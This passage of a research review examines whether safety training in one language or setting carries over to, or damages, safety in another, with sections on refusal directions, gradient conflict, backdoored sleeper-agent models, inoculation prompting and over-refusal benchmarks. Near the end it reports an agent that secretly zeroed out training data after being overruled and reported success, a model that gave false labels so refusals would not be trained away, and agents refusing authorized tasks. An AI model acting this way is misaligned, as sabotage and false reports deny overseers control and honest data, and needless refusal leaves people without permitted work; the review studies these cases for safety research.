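| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English direction eliminates nearly all refusals in every language, but removing the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English. This makes sense if the model hardly refuses in Bashkir, since the difference in average activations that defines the Bashkir direction may then have little to do with refusing.

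The Tajik direction seems to be a poor copy of the English one, but removing it nearly tripled the share of harmful requests that the model answered in Belarusian and raised the English share from 5% to 33%. The paper's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to reliably change refusals in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

Adding the English direction also partly worked, cutting the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages when something pushes its activations far enough, but an ordinary harmful request in Bashkir evidently doesn't push them that far.

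### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how far a harmful request pushes the activations in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For each language, they calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, then found how much of it lay along the English refusal direction. They call the result the retained component:

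$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction, $r_{\ell}$ is the same difference in language $\ell$, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the English direction is (3, 4) and the difference in Twi is (1, 0), the retained component is 3/25, or 12%. A negative figure means harmful requests in that language score lower along the English direction than harmless ones.

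The table gives the retained component for literal translations, at layer 16 of each model.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | -7.4% | -1.2% |
| Hausa | -0.6% | -1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | -7.4% | 27.3% | -1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve figures are below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and native speakers who read the models' answers also judged Llama's refusals relatively good in Swahili. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture made little difference to the signal in most cases.

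A low figure can mean that the difference between harmful and harmless requests is small, or that it points in a different direction than in English. Judging by the published numbers, both seem to be true. In these languages the difference was roughly 30% to 60% as large as in English, and it was nearly at right angles to the English direction in every case except Swahili in Llama.

These figures describe activations, not answers, and come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Oppong and colleagues also measured the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%, but a model can refuse in many other words. Hausa had the highest probability of the four languages, at 3.6%, even though it retained almost none of the English signal. So a low retained component doesn't reliably show whether a model will refuse in a given language.

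The contrast with Wang and colleagues may also come partly from the choice of prompts. Before calculating a direction, they dropped harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. That is reasonable for finding what refusals have in common, but it leaves out many of the requests on which safety fails.

### Registered but not refused

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic. The researchers calculated a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and checked whether it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the other languages.

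They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused.

But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose harmful requests average 10 in English, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the averages in Swahili are 5 and 1, harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, but the typical harmful request scores too low to be refused.

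Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the direction artificially, which restored many refusals in the low-resource languages, though it took a larger amount than in high-resource ones. The models still answered some requests, so a low score isn't the only cause. The researchers then built a classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. The models refused much more selectively when the direction was added only to requests classified as harmful and removed otherwise.

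A low retained component and a high AUC can both be correct, because the retained component depends on the size of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while AUC depends only on which of the two score higher. A negative retained component is harder to reconcile with a high AUC, because it means harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. The two studies therefore seem to disagree about Amharic in Llama, for example.

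Differences in their methods could explain this. Aziz and colleagues calculated the direction from ten languages and measured it at the layer where removing it most reduced refusals (layer 10 in Llama). Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported layer 16. The AUCs may also be inflated, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style as well as harmfulness.

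Aziz and colleagues have the better evidence on whether models register harm in these languages, because they changed the signal and observed what the models did. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, and one of their examples, in which Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, supports the other side.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split between detecting harm and refusing in a model tested in English and several Indic languages. The model's middle layers represented harm in much the same way in every language, though more strongly in English. The change that accompanied a refusal occurred mostly in later layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm signal. Such a model could detect harm in every language and still refuse much more often in some than in others.

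### What tools do to the signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in their five models, which made unsafe tool calls on many requests they had refused in chat. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction from the chat prompts, then measured where the matching prompts that included tools fell along that direction.

Scores fell significantly in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, including Llama, a lower score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. So in a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run will have the lower score about four times out of five.

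The researchers then tried activation patching. In runs with unsafe calls, they reset each score at one layer to its value on the matching chat prompt. If the weaker signal was causing the calls, restoring it should have stopped them.

| Model | Signal weaker with tools | AUC | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented by making no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.81 | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.76 | 20% | 13% |
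| Command-R-7B | Yes | 0.77 | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 0.79 | 90% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.86 | 13% | 9% |

Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma. In most of the successes, the model made no tool call at all. When a patched model did make a call, the call was still unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The signal seems to have much more effect on whether a model makes a call than on whether the call is safe.

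Gemma's 90% is less impressive than it looks because only about 40 of its 300 prompts had originally led to an unsafe call. Arditi and colleagues also accept a direction only if removing it hardly changes a model's answers to harmless requests, and Gemma's direction failed this check by a wide margin. Changing the direction may have disrupted tool use generally instead of restoring a refusal.

### Why prediction is not cause

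Llama shows the difference most clearly. Its score was the best predictor of unsafe calls, but it didn't fall when tools were available, and resetting it prevented a smaller share of unsafe calls than in any other model. Something that influences both the score and the call would produce this pattern. For example, a blatantly criminal request might raise the score and also make the model less likely to act through some other part of the network, so that the score would predict the call without controlling it.

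Another possible explanation is that a refusal depends on several directions or layers, so resetting one number at one layer restores only part of it. Llama may also represent harm differently when it has tools. The direction calculated from its tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the one from chat, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The chat direction may therefore have missed much of how Llama represents harm when it has tools.

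Even in chat, the direction did not always control refusals. Removing it made Command-R, Mistral and Llama refuse less, as Arditi and colleagues would predict, but Qwen's refusal rate rose from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. For those two models, "refusal direction" may be the wrong name for what Gupta and colleagues found. The tool prompts were also worded differently from the chat prompts, so the wording, rather than the tools, may have weakened the signal.

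*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* keeps the user's request the same and finds that models with tools still represent its harmfulness clearly, but the request has to look considerably more harmful before they refuse it. In the invented Swahili example, harmful requests scored lower while the threshold for refusing stayed at 6. With tools, the threshold seems to rise, perhaps from 6 to 9, which also lets more harmful requests through.

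The same study tested whether chat and tool use rely on the same neurons, the individual units within a layer. In seven models, disabling the neurons most important to one setting's harm signal weakened that signal more than disabling the neurons most important to the other setting's. So the two settings rely on partly different neurons, which could explain why safety training in chat helps less with tool use.

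We can't tell from this whether training caused the faint signal in Bashkir or the high threshold with tools. To find out, researchers would need to measure both in the same model before and after safety training in another context.

### How training in one context could damage another

Safety training in one context could worsen behaviour in another because both rely on some of the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is good evidence that languages share some of the parameters responsible for refusals. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that disabling components shared between English and other languages raised the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B in those languages from 33% to 92%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components made almost no difference. If English training adjusts a component that Swahili also uses, refusals in Swahili may improve or get worse.

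Calculus gives a rough test for which will happen. A model's loss on a set of examples measures how far it is from giving the desired answers, so lower is better. The gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise if each parameter increased. To reduce the loss on context A, training moves every parameter a small step against A's gradient:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_A$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $g_A$ for the gradient on A. The loss on another context, B, changes by approximately its own gradient times the movement of the parameters:

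$$\Delta L_B \approx g_B \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta) = -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on A also helps B. If it is negative, B gets worse.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of its loss is (3, 1) on A and (-1, 2) on B. The dot product is 3 × (-1) + 1 × 2 = -1. With a step size of 0.1, training on A lowers the first parameter by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. Lowering the first parameter adds 0.3 to B's loss. Lowering the second reduces the loss on both contexts, by 0.2 on B. B's loss therefore rises by 0.1 overall, while A's falls by 1.0.

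With other gradients for B, the same step on A would give partial transfer or no transfer at all.

| Gradient on B | Dot product with (3, 1) | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | -1.0 | -0.5 | Partial transfer |
| (-1, 3) | 0 | -1.0 | 0 | A wider gap, with B unchanged |
| (-1, 2) | -1 | -1.0 | +0.1 | Negative transfer |

A's loss improves more than B's in every row, so a gap opens between them even if they started equal. Most of the explanations proposed so far fit the first two rows. If refusal training did not carry over to Bashkir, or if a model working as an agent reverts to its pretraining behaviour, the model will be less safe in that context than in English chat, but no less safe than it was before the training. Only an explanation that fits the last row predicts that the training itself does damage.

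Both contexts can still improve when their gradients are opposed. In this example, training on A alone causes the damage. A step along the average of (3, 1) and (-1, 2), which is (1, 1.5), would lower the loss on both.

The calculation only approximates the effect of one small training step. Gradients change during training, so later steps may reverse the rise in loss or add to it. A small rise may also leave every answer unchanged if the model was already refusing with high probability.

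Training in one context could make a model's behaviour worse in another if both contexts share a threshold for refusing. Suppose harmful requests score 10 in English and 7 in Greek, and the model refuses anything above 6. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals in English trains the model until the threshold rises to 8. The model still refuses harmful requests in English, but now answers them in Greek. Something like this may have happened to the smaller Olmo 3 in its later training, though nobody has reported measuring its threshold in the two languages.

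### Has anyone measured this conflict?

Researchers have measured conflicting gradients in many settings, but apparently not between safety training in one context and safety in another. The concept comes from training a single model on several tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative, and proposes removing the conflicting part by projection.

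The closest measurements compare safety with the model's other training goals. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the gradients for safety and for a user's task when the user's data was clean. It fell to -0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and to -0.16 when all of it was. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the two gradients were opposed in a large fraction of training steps. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) compares safety and general usefulness separately for each attention head, a small component within a layer, which could reveal local conflicts that an overall figure would miss.

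These results show that safety training can conflict with other training, but not that teaching a model to refuse in English conflicts with teaching it to refuse in Swahili. *PiKE* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the two usually conflict. It reports that gradients rarely conflict when large language models train on a mixture of data, and that most either point in similar directions or are nearly at right angles.

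*Who Bridges Safety?* derives the same formula for safety training across languages, and points out that shared components are not enough if the gradients don't align. To check whether they do, the paper compares how strongly each neuron responds to harmful and harmless requests in English and in other languages. The responses were similar in every language tested. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the gradients align, because two languages can activate the same neurons and still need different changes to those neurons' parameters.

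(An appendix table in the same paper seems to show that training Qwen3-8B on English alone raised its ASR on one multilingual test from 15.2% to 23.4%. Judging by another table, the starting rates for the two tests were probably swapped, so this is unlikely to be a real case of harm.)

The gradients could be measured directly in any open model, but the results would need careful interpretation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that, with billions of parameters, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine similarity close to zero can hide a real relationship. The results were clearer when the analysis included only the thousand parameters that safety training had changed most. A small negative cosine, such as the value of about -0.14 in the two-parameter example, could also matter a great deal, because the change in loss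 depends on the size of the gradients as well as the angle between them.

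## Can training increase harmful behaviour in a context it did not cover?

Yes, in several experiments models became more harmful in situations their training hadn't covered. But most of these experiments didn't test safety training on its own, and some didn't train a model at all. The closest case to negative transfer from safety training is an experiment that tried to make a model forget false news stories. One version of the training made the model repeat them more often in other languages.

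### Preference training and bias

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers, then either direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting models with the pretrained ones on five tests.

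The models became much more biased, agreeing with stereotypes about groups of people more than 80% of the time after training, up from less than 40% before. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by a quarter, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxic language barely changed. The only clear improvement was in ethics, where the models failed to recognize about 39% of immoral acts as wrong, down from 57%.

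The changes in bias and ethics may have the same cause. In the bias test, a model fails if it says yes when asked whether it agrees with a stereotype. In the ethics test, yes is always the correct answer, because the question is whether an act is against human morality and every act in the test was immoral. Training that made a model more likely to say yes would therefore make it look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users, but use this to explain only the bias.

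Later work supports the finding on truthfulness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that confident errors increase over successive stages of post-training. The finding on privacy is less secure. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that a DPO stage judged on helpfulness alone cut leaks in response to direct requests from 32% to 4% in the larger Apertus model, though another kind of failure became more common at the same stage. The drop in leaks is at odds with Li and colleagues' view that helpfulness data made models more willing to hand over whatever a user asked for.

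None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety data. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) does so for a different problem, in which models silently depart from the task they were given. In a training run without any safety data, SFT still raised the rate of this problem by 8.7 percentage points, and DPO raised it by another 11.5. Ordinary post-training can therefore cause this problem on its own, and the same may be true of the harms that Li and colleagues found.

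### Bias that direct questions miss

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's post-trained version. Explicit questions asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit questions asked the model to match the words itself. The table shows how often each version linked "black" with something negative.

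| Type of question | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the bias that models showed when asked directly, but bias on the indirect test rose by 27 points. An unbiased model would match the words at random and score about 50% on that test.

Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. When they replaced the two words with names that suggest a person's race, biased answers fell to 38.5%. They also changed the activations of the smaller 8B model to make it treat the words as races, and its biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The safety training seems to work only when the model recognizes that the subject is race.

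That explains why the training didn't help with implicit questions, but it doesn't fully explain why bias rose. The pretrained model scored close to 50% on both kinds of question, possibly because it hadn't yet learned to follow instructions and often answered at random. Post-training may therefore have exposed an association that the model already had. The comparison also covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so safety training may not have caused the rise.

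*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that methods aimed at racial bias lowered a combined score for fairness and language ability by 3.2 points on questions about professions. But the score also fell by 1.7 points on questions about race, so the methods may have made the models worse overall instead of moving bias from one subject to another.

### Removing false news in some languages

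Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained nine versions of a Llama 3 model on false claims about 100 news stories, using a different language for each version. The false claims spread across languages. For example, a model trained on the claims only in German also repeated them in English.

The researchers then tried to make each model forget the claims. They trained it to raise its loss on false articles while continuing to lower its loss on true ones. They stopped training early if the model's answers about real news became more than 20% worse.

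The table shows how the number of false answers changed when the claims were originally in a language other than English. The last two columns leave out English and the original language.

| Language used for removal | Asked in English | Asked in the original language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | -90% | -55% | -63% | Smaller fall, with some rises |
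| The original language | +11% | -97% | Little change | -84% |
| Twenty unrelated languages | +30% | Not reported | +25% | +117% |

Removal in English mostly produced partial transfer, but false answers increased in some low-resource languages, especially Armenian. The largest increases came from removal in 20 languages that were neither English nor the original language. These are relative changes, so a model that had given 20 false answers to 100 questions in a low-resource language would give about 43 after removal.

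English-only removal produced negative transfer compared with the model before the removal. Lu and Koehn suggest that raising the loss allows shortcuts that suppress a claim in one language without removing what the model has learned. They got their best result by splitting the same amount of data equally between English and the original language, which eliminated nearly all false answers in every language they tested. English-only removal therefore also does worse than safety data spread over more contexts, a stricter baseline that few other studies include.

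The experiment is limited evidence about safety training because forgetting a planted claim differs from learning to refuse a request, and raising the loss is a cruder method than DPO. The researchers also did not train a comparison copy on unrelated text in the same 20 languages, and that training might have disturbed the model too.

A follow-up study shows that a test can easily miss this kind of harm. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught two models personal details about 40 invented people in five languages, then tried to remove some of those details using only English. Qwen2 then began to answer almost every question in Chinese, often still giving the details. The standard scores compared its answers with reference answers in the language of the question, so they counted correct answers in Chinese as forgotten. By those scores, Qwen2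 had forgotten everything in English, German, Korean and Russian. Lu and Koehn used another model to judge the content of each answer, so their results are less vulnerable to this mistake.

### Fixes that leave a trigger

Safety training can also stop a behaviour in ordinary tests but leave it in place for particular situations. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave whenever the input contained a certain trigger. The behaviour survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke misbehaviour. People often cite the paper for a stronger result, that adversarial training taught models to hide the behaviour better. Better hiding would make the behaviour harder to find, but it would be negative transfer only if the models also did more harm than before in some situation.

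Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether something similar can happen when nobody plants a trigger. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous advice or praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They trained GPT-4o in this way, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

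The repaired model behaved well on ordinary questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as text inside a Python program, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The repair had greatly reduced misbehaviour in this context too, so this is a case of partial transfer.

Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to cheat on tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehaviour in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Again, the training didn't increase the misbehaviour.

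Another fix, called inoculation prompting, did seem to make a behaviour worse in one context. The developer adds an instruction to the training data that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, hoping the model won't show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without the extra instruction gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format used for the 90 answers.

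The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, seven of the ten models almost never called themselves Hitler. But when the researchers put the instruction back, those seven called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect.

The 31% and the near 100% aren't fully comparable, because the uninoculated models had no instruction in the first test. When Dubiński and colleagues tried the same instructions on those models, some raised the rate and others lowered it, with no clear pattern. So inoculation probably strengthened the response to its own instruction. The effect on misaligned answers in general was much smaller. Inoculated models gave them 13% of the time with the instruction, compared with 11% for uninoculated models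 without it. A different inoculation instruction left a much narrower trigger.

Inoculation can still be useful. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. In further tests, Dubiński and colleagues found that the trigger was usually weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

### Safety instructions in Japanese

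*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the same safety instructions made groups of agents behave better in English and worse in Japanese. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment.) The study, which has attracted attention under the name "alignment backfire", changed the agents' prompts rather than training them.

Each simulation put ten characters, all played by Llama 3.3 70B, in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the story introduced sexual coercion, punishment for anyone who resisted and finally an order to be silent. Fukui varied how many characters had a prompt telling them to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. The number ranged from none to all ten, with 15 runs for each of five proportions in each language.

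The main measure, the collective pathology index, counts how often agents write private thoughts, use sexual words and use protective words. Fukui puts the three counts on a common scale, adds the first two and subtracts the third. To compare groups with and without the safety prompt, the study uses Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual runs vary:

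$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{10} - \bar{x}_{0}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{10}$ is the average index when all ten agents have the safety prompt, $\bar{x}_{0}$ is the average when none do, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the runs, and $J$ is a small correction for having few runs. In Japanese, the averages were 1.00 and -0.52, $s$ was about 1.92 and $J$ about 0.97, so $g$ is 0.97 × 1.52 / 1.92, or 0.77. In English, $g$ was -1.84. An effect of 0.8 is large by the usual convention, so the English improvement was very large.

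The Japanese result is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.92, and its p-value is 0.038, which means that a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the prompt had no effect. This part of the study was exploratory, and Fukui hadn't predicted the reversal. When Fukui repeated the test with two other models, the Japanese index fell in both, with $g$ at -0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and -0.14 for a Qwen model, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the Japanese agents got the safety prompt in English or in translation, which could matter a great deal.

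It is also doubtful that a higher index means more harm. With the safety prompt, the Japanese agents used protective language 1.6 times as often, and their rate of refusing the order to be silent rose from 52% to 74%. The index must have risen because the agents wrote more private thoughts or used more sexual words. But an agent that names a sexual act to object to it may use the same words as one that takes part.

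Fukui replies, in effect, that the protective language was the wrong kind. In Japanese, about 89% of it appealed to group harmony instead of confronting the abuse, compared with 41% in English. This difference could make Japanese agents less useful to a victim. But the proportion was the same without the safety prompt, so it can't easily explain why adding the prompt raised the index.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

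Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how training unrelated to safety affects refusals. They translated 1,000 harmless questions and answers into eight languages and trained six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on each language separately. They ran each training three times and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the training language.

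Training increased compliance with harmful requests in some cases and reduced it in others. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, although its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whichever language the researchers used. The smallest Qwen model usually complied less after training, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so the training may have damaged it.

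In one example, a small Llama model trained on harmless Chinese data answered an English request for the most covert place in London to commit murder. A copy trained on the same data in English refused.

The Llama results show negative transfer between languages, but safety training did not cause it. They matter here mainly as a reason to include a control copy trained on unrelated data, since 1,000 harmless examples were enough to change refusals this much. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers chose a training method that allowed large changes, so the effect may be weaker in a large model.

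*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some harmless data is more dangerous than the rest. The researchers added alarming keywords to harmless instructions so that Llama-3.1-8B tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers. This taught the model to answer instructions it had tended to refuse, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would also start answering harmful requests.

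| Keywords added | Refused before training | Harmful requests not refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random place | 33% | 11% |
| Two, at random places | 43% | 32% |
| Four, at random places | 91% | 69% |
| Four, at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |

The keywords did the most damage when they caused many refusals and appeared in unpredictable places. If they always came at the end, the model could learn to ignore that part of the instruction and keep its other refusals, but scattered keywords seem to have made it less likely to refuse in general. Each row comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable. The last column counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, even if it would not have helped a criminal.

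Wang and colleagues then rewrote whole instructions to make refusals more likely, and found that training on these weakened safety in three models. They designed their data to have this effect, so an ordinary developer wouldn't produce it by accident on the same scale. But an obvious way to reduce over-refusal is much the same: training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses. This could be why the smaller Olmo 3 became less safe in other languages during its later training.

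### When a model acts on its values

Safety training might also do harm if the objections a model learns in chat carry over to agentic tasks. A model that objects to something in chat can only refuse or argue, but an agent with the same objection can interfere. The case studies by Lynch and colleagues include several models that interfered in simulations.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove a model's ability to report on itself. After it objected and was overruled, it secretly replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the training run would finish normally but change nothing, and reported success. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Most other models also intervened in some runs, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20, but they nearly always told the team.

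Another experiment gives clearer evidence about motive. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction to help distress AI systems or assist with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt stated instead that the wrong label would be penalized, the rate was 3%. With an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still mislabelled 17% of the transcripts in the first condition.

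Developers might reasonably want a model to oppose mass surveillance, and refusing to label the transcripts would have been an acceptable way to act on that value. Giving a false label corrupts the data that people use to oversee models. Safety training may have taught Claude the value without teaching it which ways of acting on it are acceptable for an agent.

But Lynch and colleagues tested only finished models. A version without the safety training might have mislabelled less because it didn't care about surveillance, or more because it cared less about honesty. The researchers also searched for scenarios that would produce failures and chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so the much lower mislabelling rates for other developers' models (1% to 14%) don't show that those models are more honest judges.

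### Which cases come closest?

The table ranks the main cases, including the smaller Olmo 3, by how well they show negative transfer from safety training.

| Case | Was it safety training? | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False news removed in 20 languages (Lu and Koehn) | Closely related | The model before removal | It didn't teach refusals |
| 2. Inoculation against a Hitler persona (Dubiński and colleagues) | A safety measure within other training | The same training without it | The test prompts differed |
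| 3. Smaller Olmo 3 in other languages | In part | The model after SFT | The later stages covered much else |
| 4. Implicit racial bias (Sun and colleagues) | In part | The pretrained model | That model may have been guessing |
| 5. Agreement with stereotypes (Li and colleagues) | In part | The pretrained model | The models may just say yes more often |
| 6. Harmless requests that look harmful (Wang and colleagues) | No | The model before training | The data was designed to weaken refusals |
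| 7. Harmless data in nine languages (Hawkins and colleagues) | No | The model before training | It had nothing to do with safety |
| 8. Safety prompts in Japanese (Fukui) | No training | Agents without the prompt | One model and a doubtful index |
| 9. Sabotage and false labels (Lynch and colleagues) | Unknown | No earlier version | The cause could lie anywhere in training |

The table orders the cases by how much they show about safety training, not by the strength of their evidence. Hawkins and colleagues have some of the most thorough evidence, with repeated runs on six models, but it supports a different claim. Olmo 3 would probably rank first if its English safety examples turned out to have caused the harm.

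Developers most need to know whether giving a model more refusal training in only one context can make it less safe in another where it already refused harmful requests. None of these studies, including the strongest, found that a model trained this way became less safe in the second context than a copy trained on unrelated data.

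## Does safety training cause needless refusals and less useful agents?

Safety training often does both, but how much depends heavily on the model and the training data. In one set of experiments from October 2026, Olmo-3-7B refused about seven times as many harmless requests after safety training as before, while Apertus-8B, trained the same way, refused fewer.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

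If a chatbot needlessly refuses a question, the user can usually look for the answer elsewhere. But an agent may be responsible for getting something done. In Plaut's example, an agent is asked to send firefighters to a fire, and if it refuses, the building keeps burning. The agent could also do harm by ignoring emergency procedures, so the safe response is to carry out the request carefully.

Over-refusal in chat makes a model less useful but not less safe, so it doesn't count as negative transfer. When the model acts as an agent, however, needless refusals can also make it less safe. If safety training in chat taught a model to avoid anything that sounds dangerous, that habit could make it a less safe dispatcher, though no experiment so far has traced such a failure to chat training.

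Agents can also refuse too late. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that some agents make several tool calls on a harmful task before they refuse it. An agent that gave up partway through a harmless task might leave a database half updated.

Some newer tests account for needless refusals. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there was a clear safe way to finish the task. In 12.5% of its results, which it categorises separately, models avoided harm only by abandoning the task or refusing unnecessarily.

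Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, measured needless caution in current models. They built 1,000 sets of four tasks, with the same tools and workflow within each set. Each set includes one task that looks risky but is authorized and one that looks routine but is forbidden. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Completed risky-looking authorized tasks | Stayed safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
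|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The uncensored Qwen model, which has lost most of its refusals, completes 90% of the authorized tasks, so the ordinary version probably fails most of them out of caution rather than lack of skill. But the uncensored version also acts unsafely on a third of the forbidden tasks.

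Kimi K3 completes twice as many authorized tasks as GPT-5.5 and is equally safe on the forbidden ones, so GPT-5.5 could presumably be much more useful without becoming less safe, at least on tasks like these.

### Refusal training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of training itself on four open models that could already follow instructions and refuse requests. They trained the models further on MSafeTemp, a dataset they had made by filling in the blanks in translated prompts.

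The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Refusals of harmful requests accounted for about 10% of the training weight, helpful answers to harmless requests for 16%, and general instruction data for the rest. Many of the harmless requests shared wording with a harmful one. The researchers also added short harmless requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain", because otherwise almost all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals.

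The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of each model's own answers. In 91% of the pairs for Apertus-8B, the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected one was a needless refusal, so this stage mainly corrected excessive caution.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal on the HarmBench prompts, averaged over 60 languages.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after SFT | Over-refusal after DPO |
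|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
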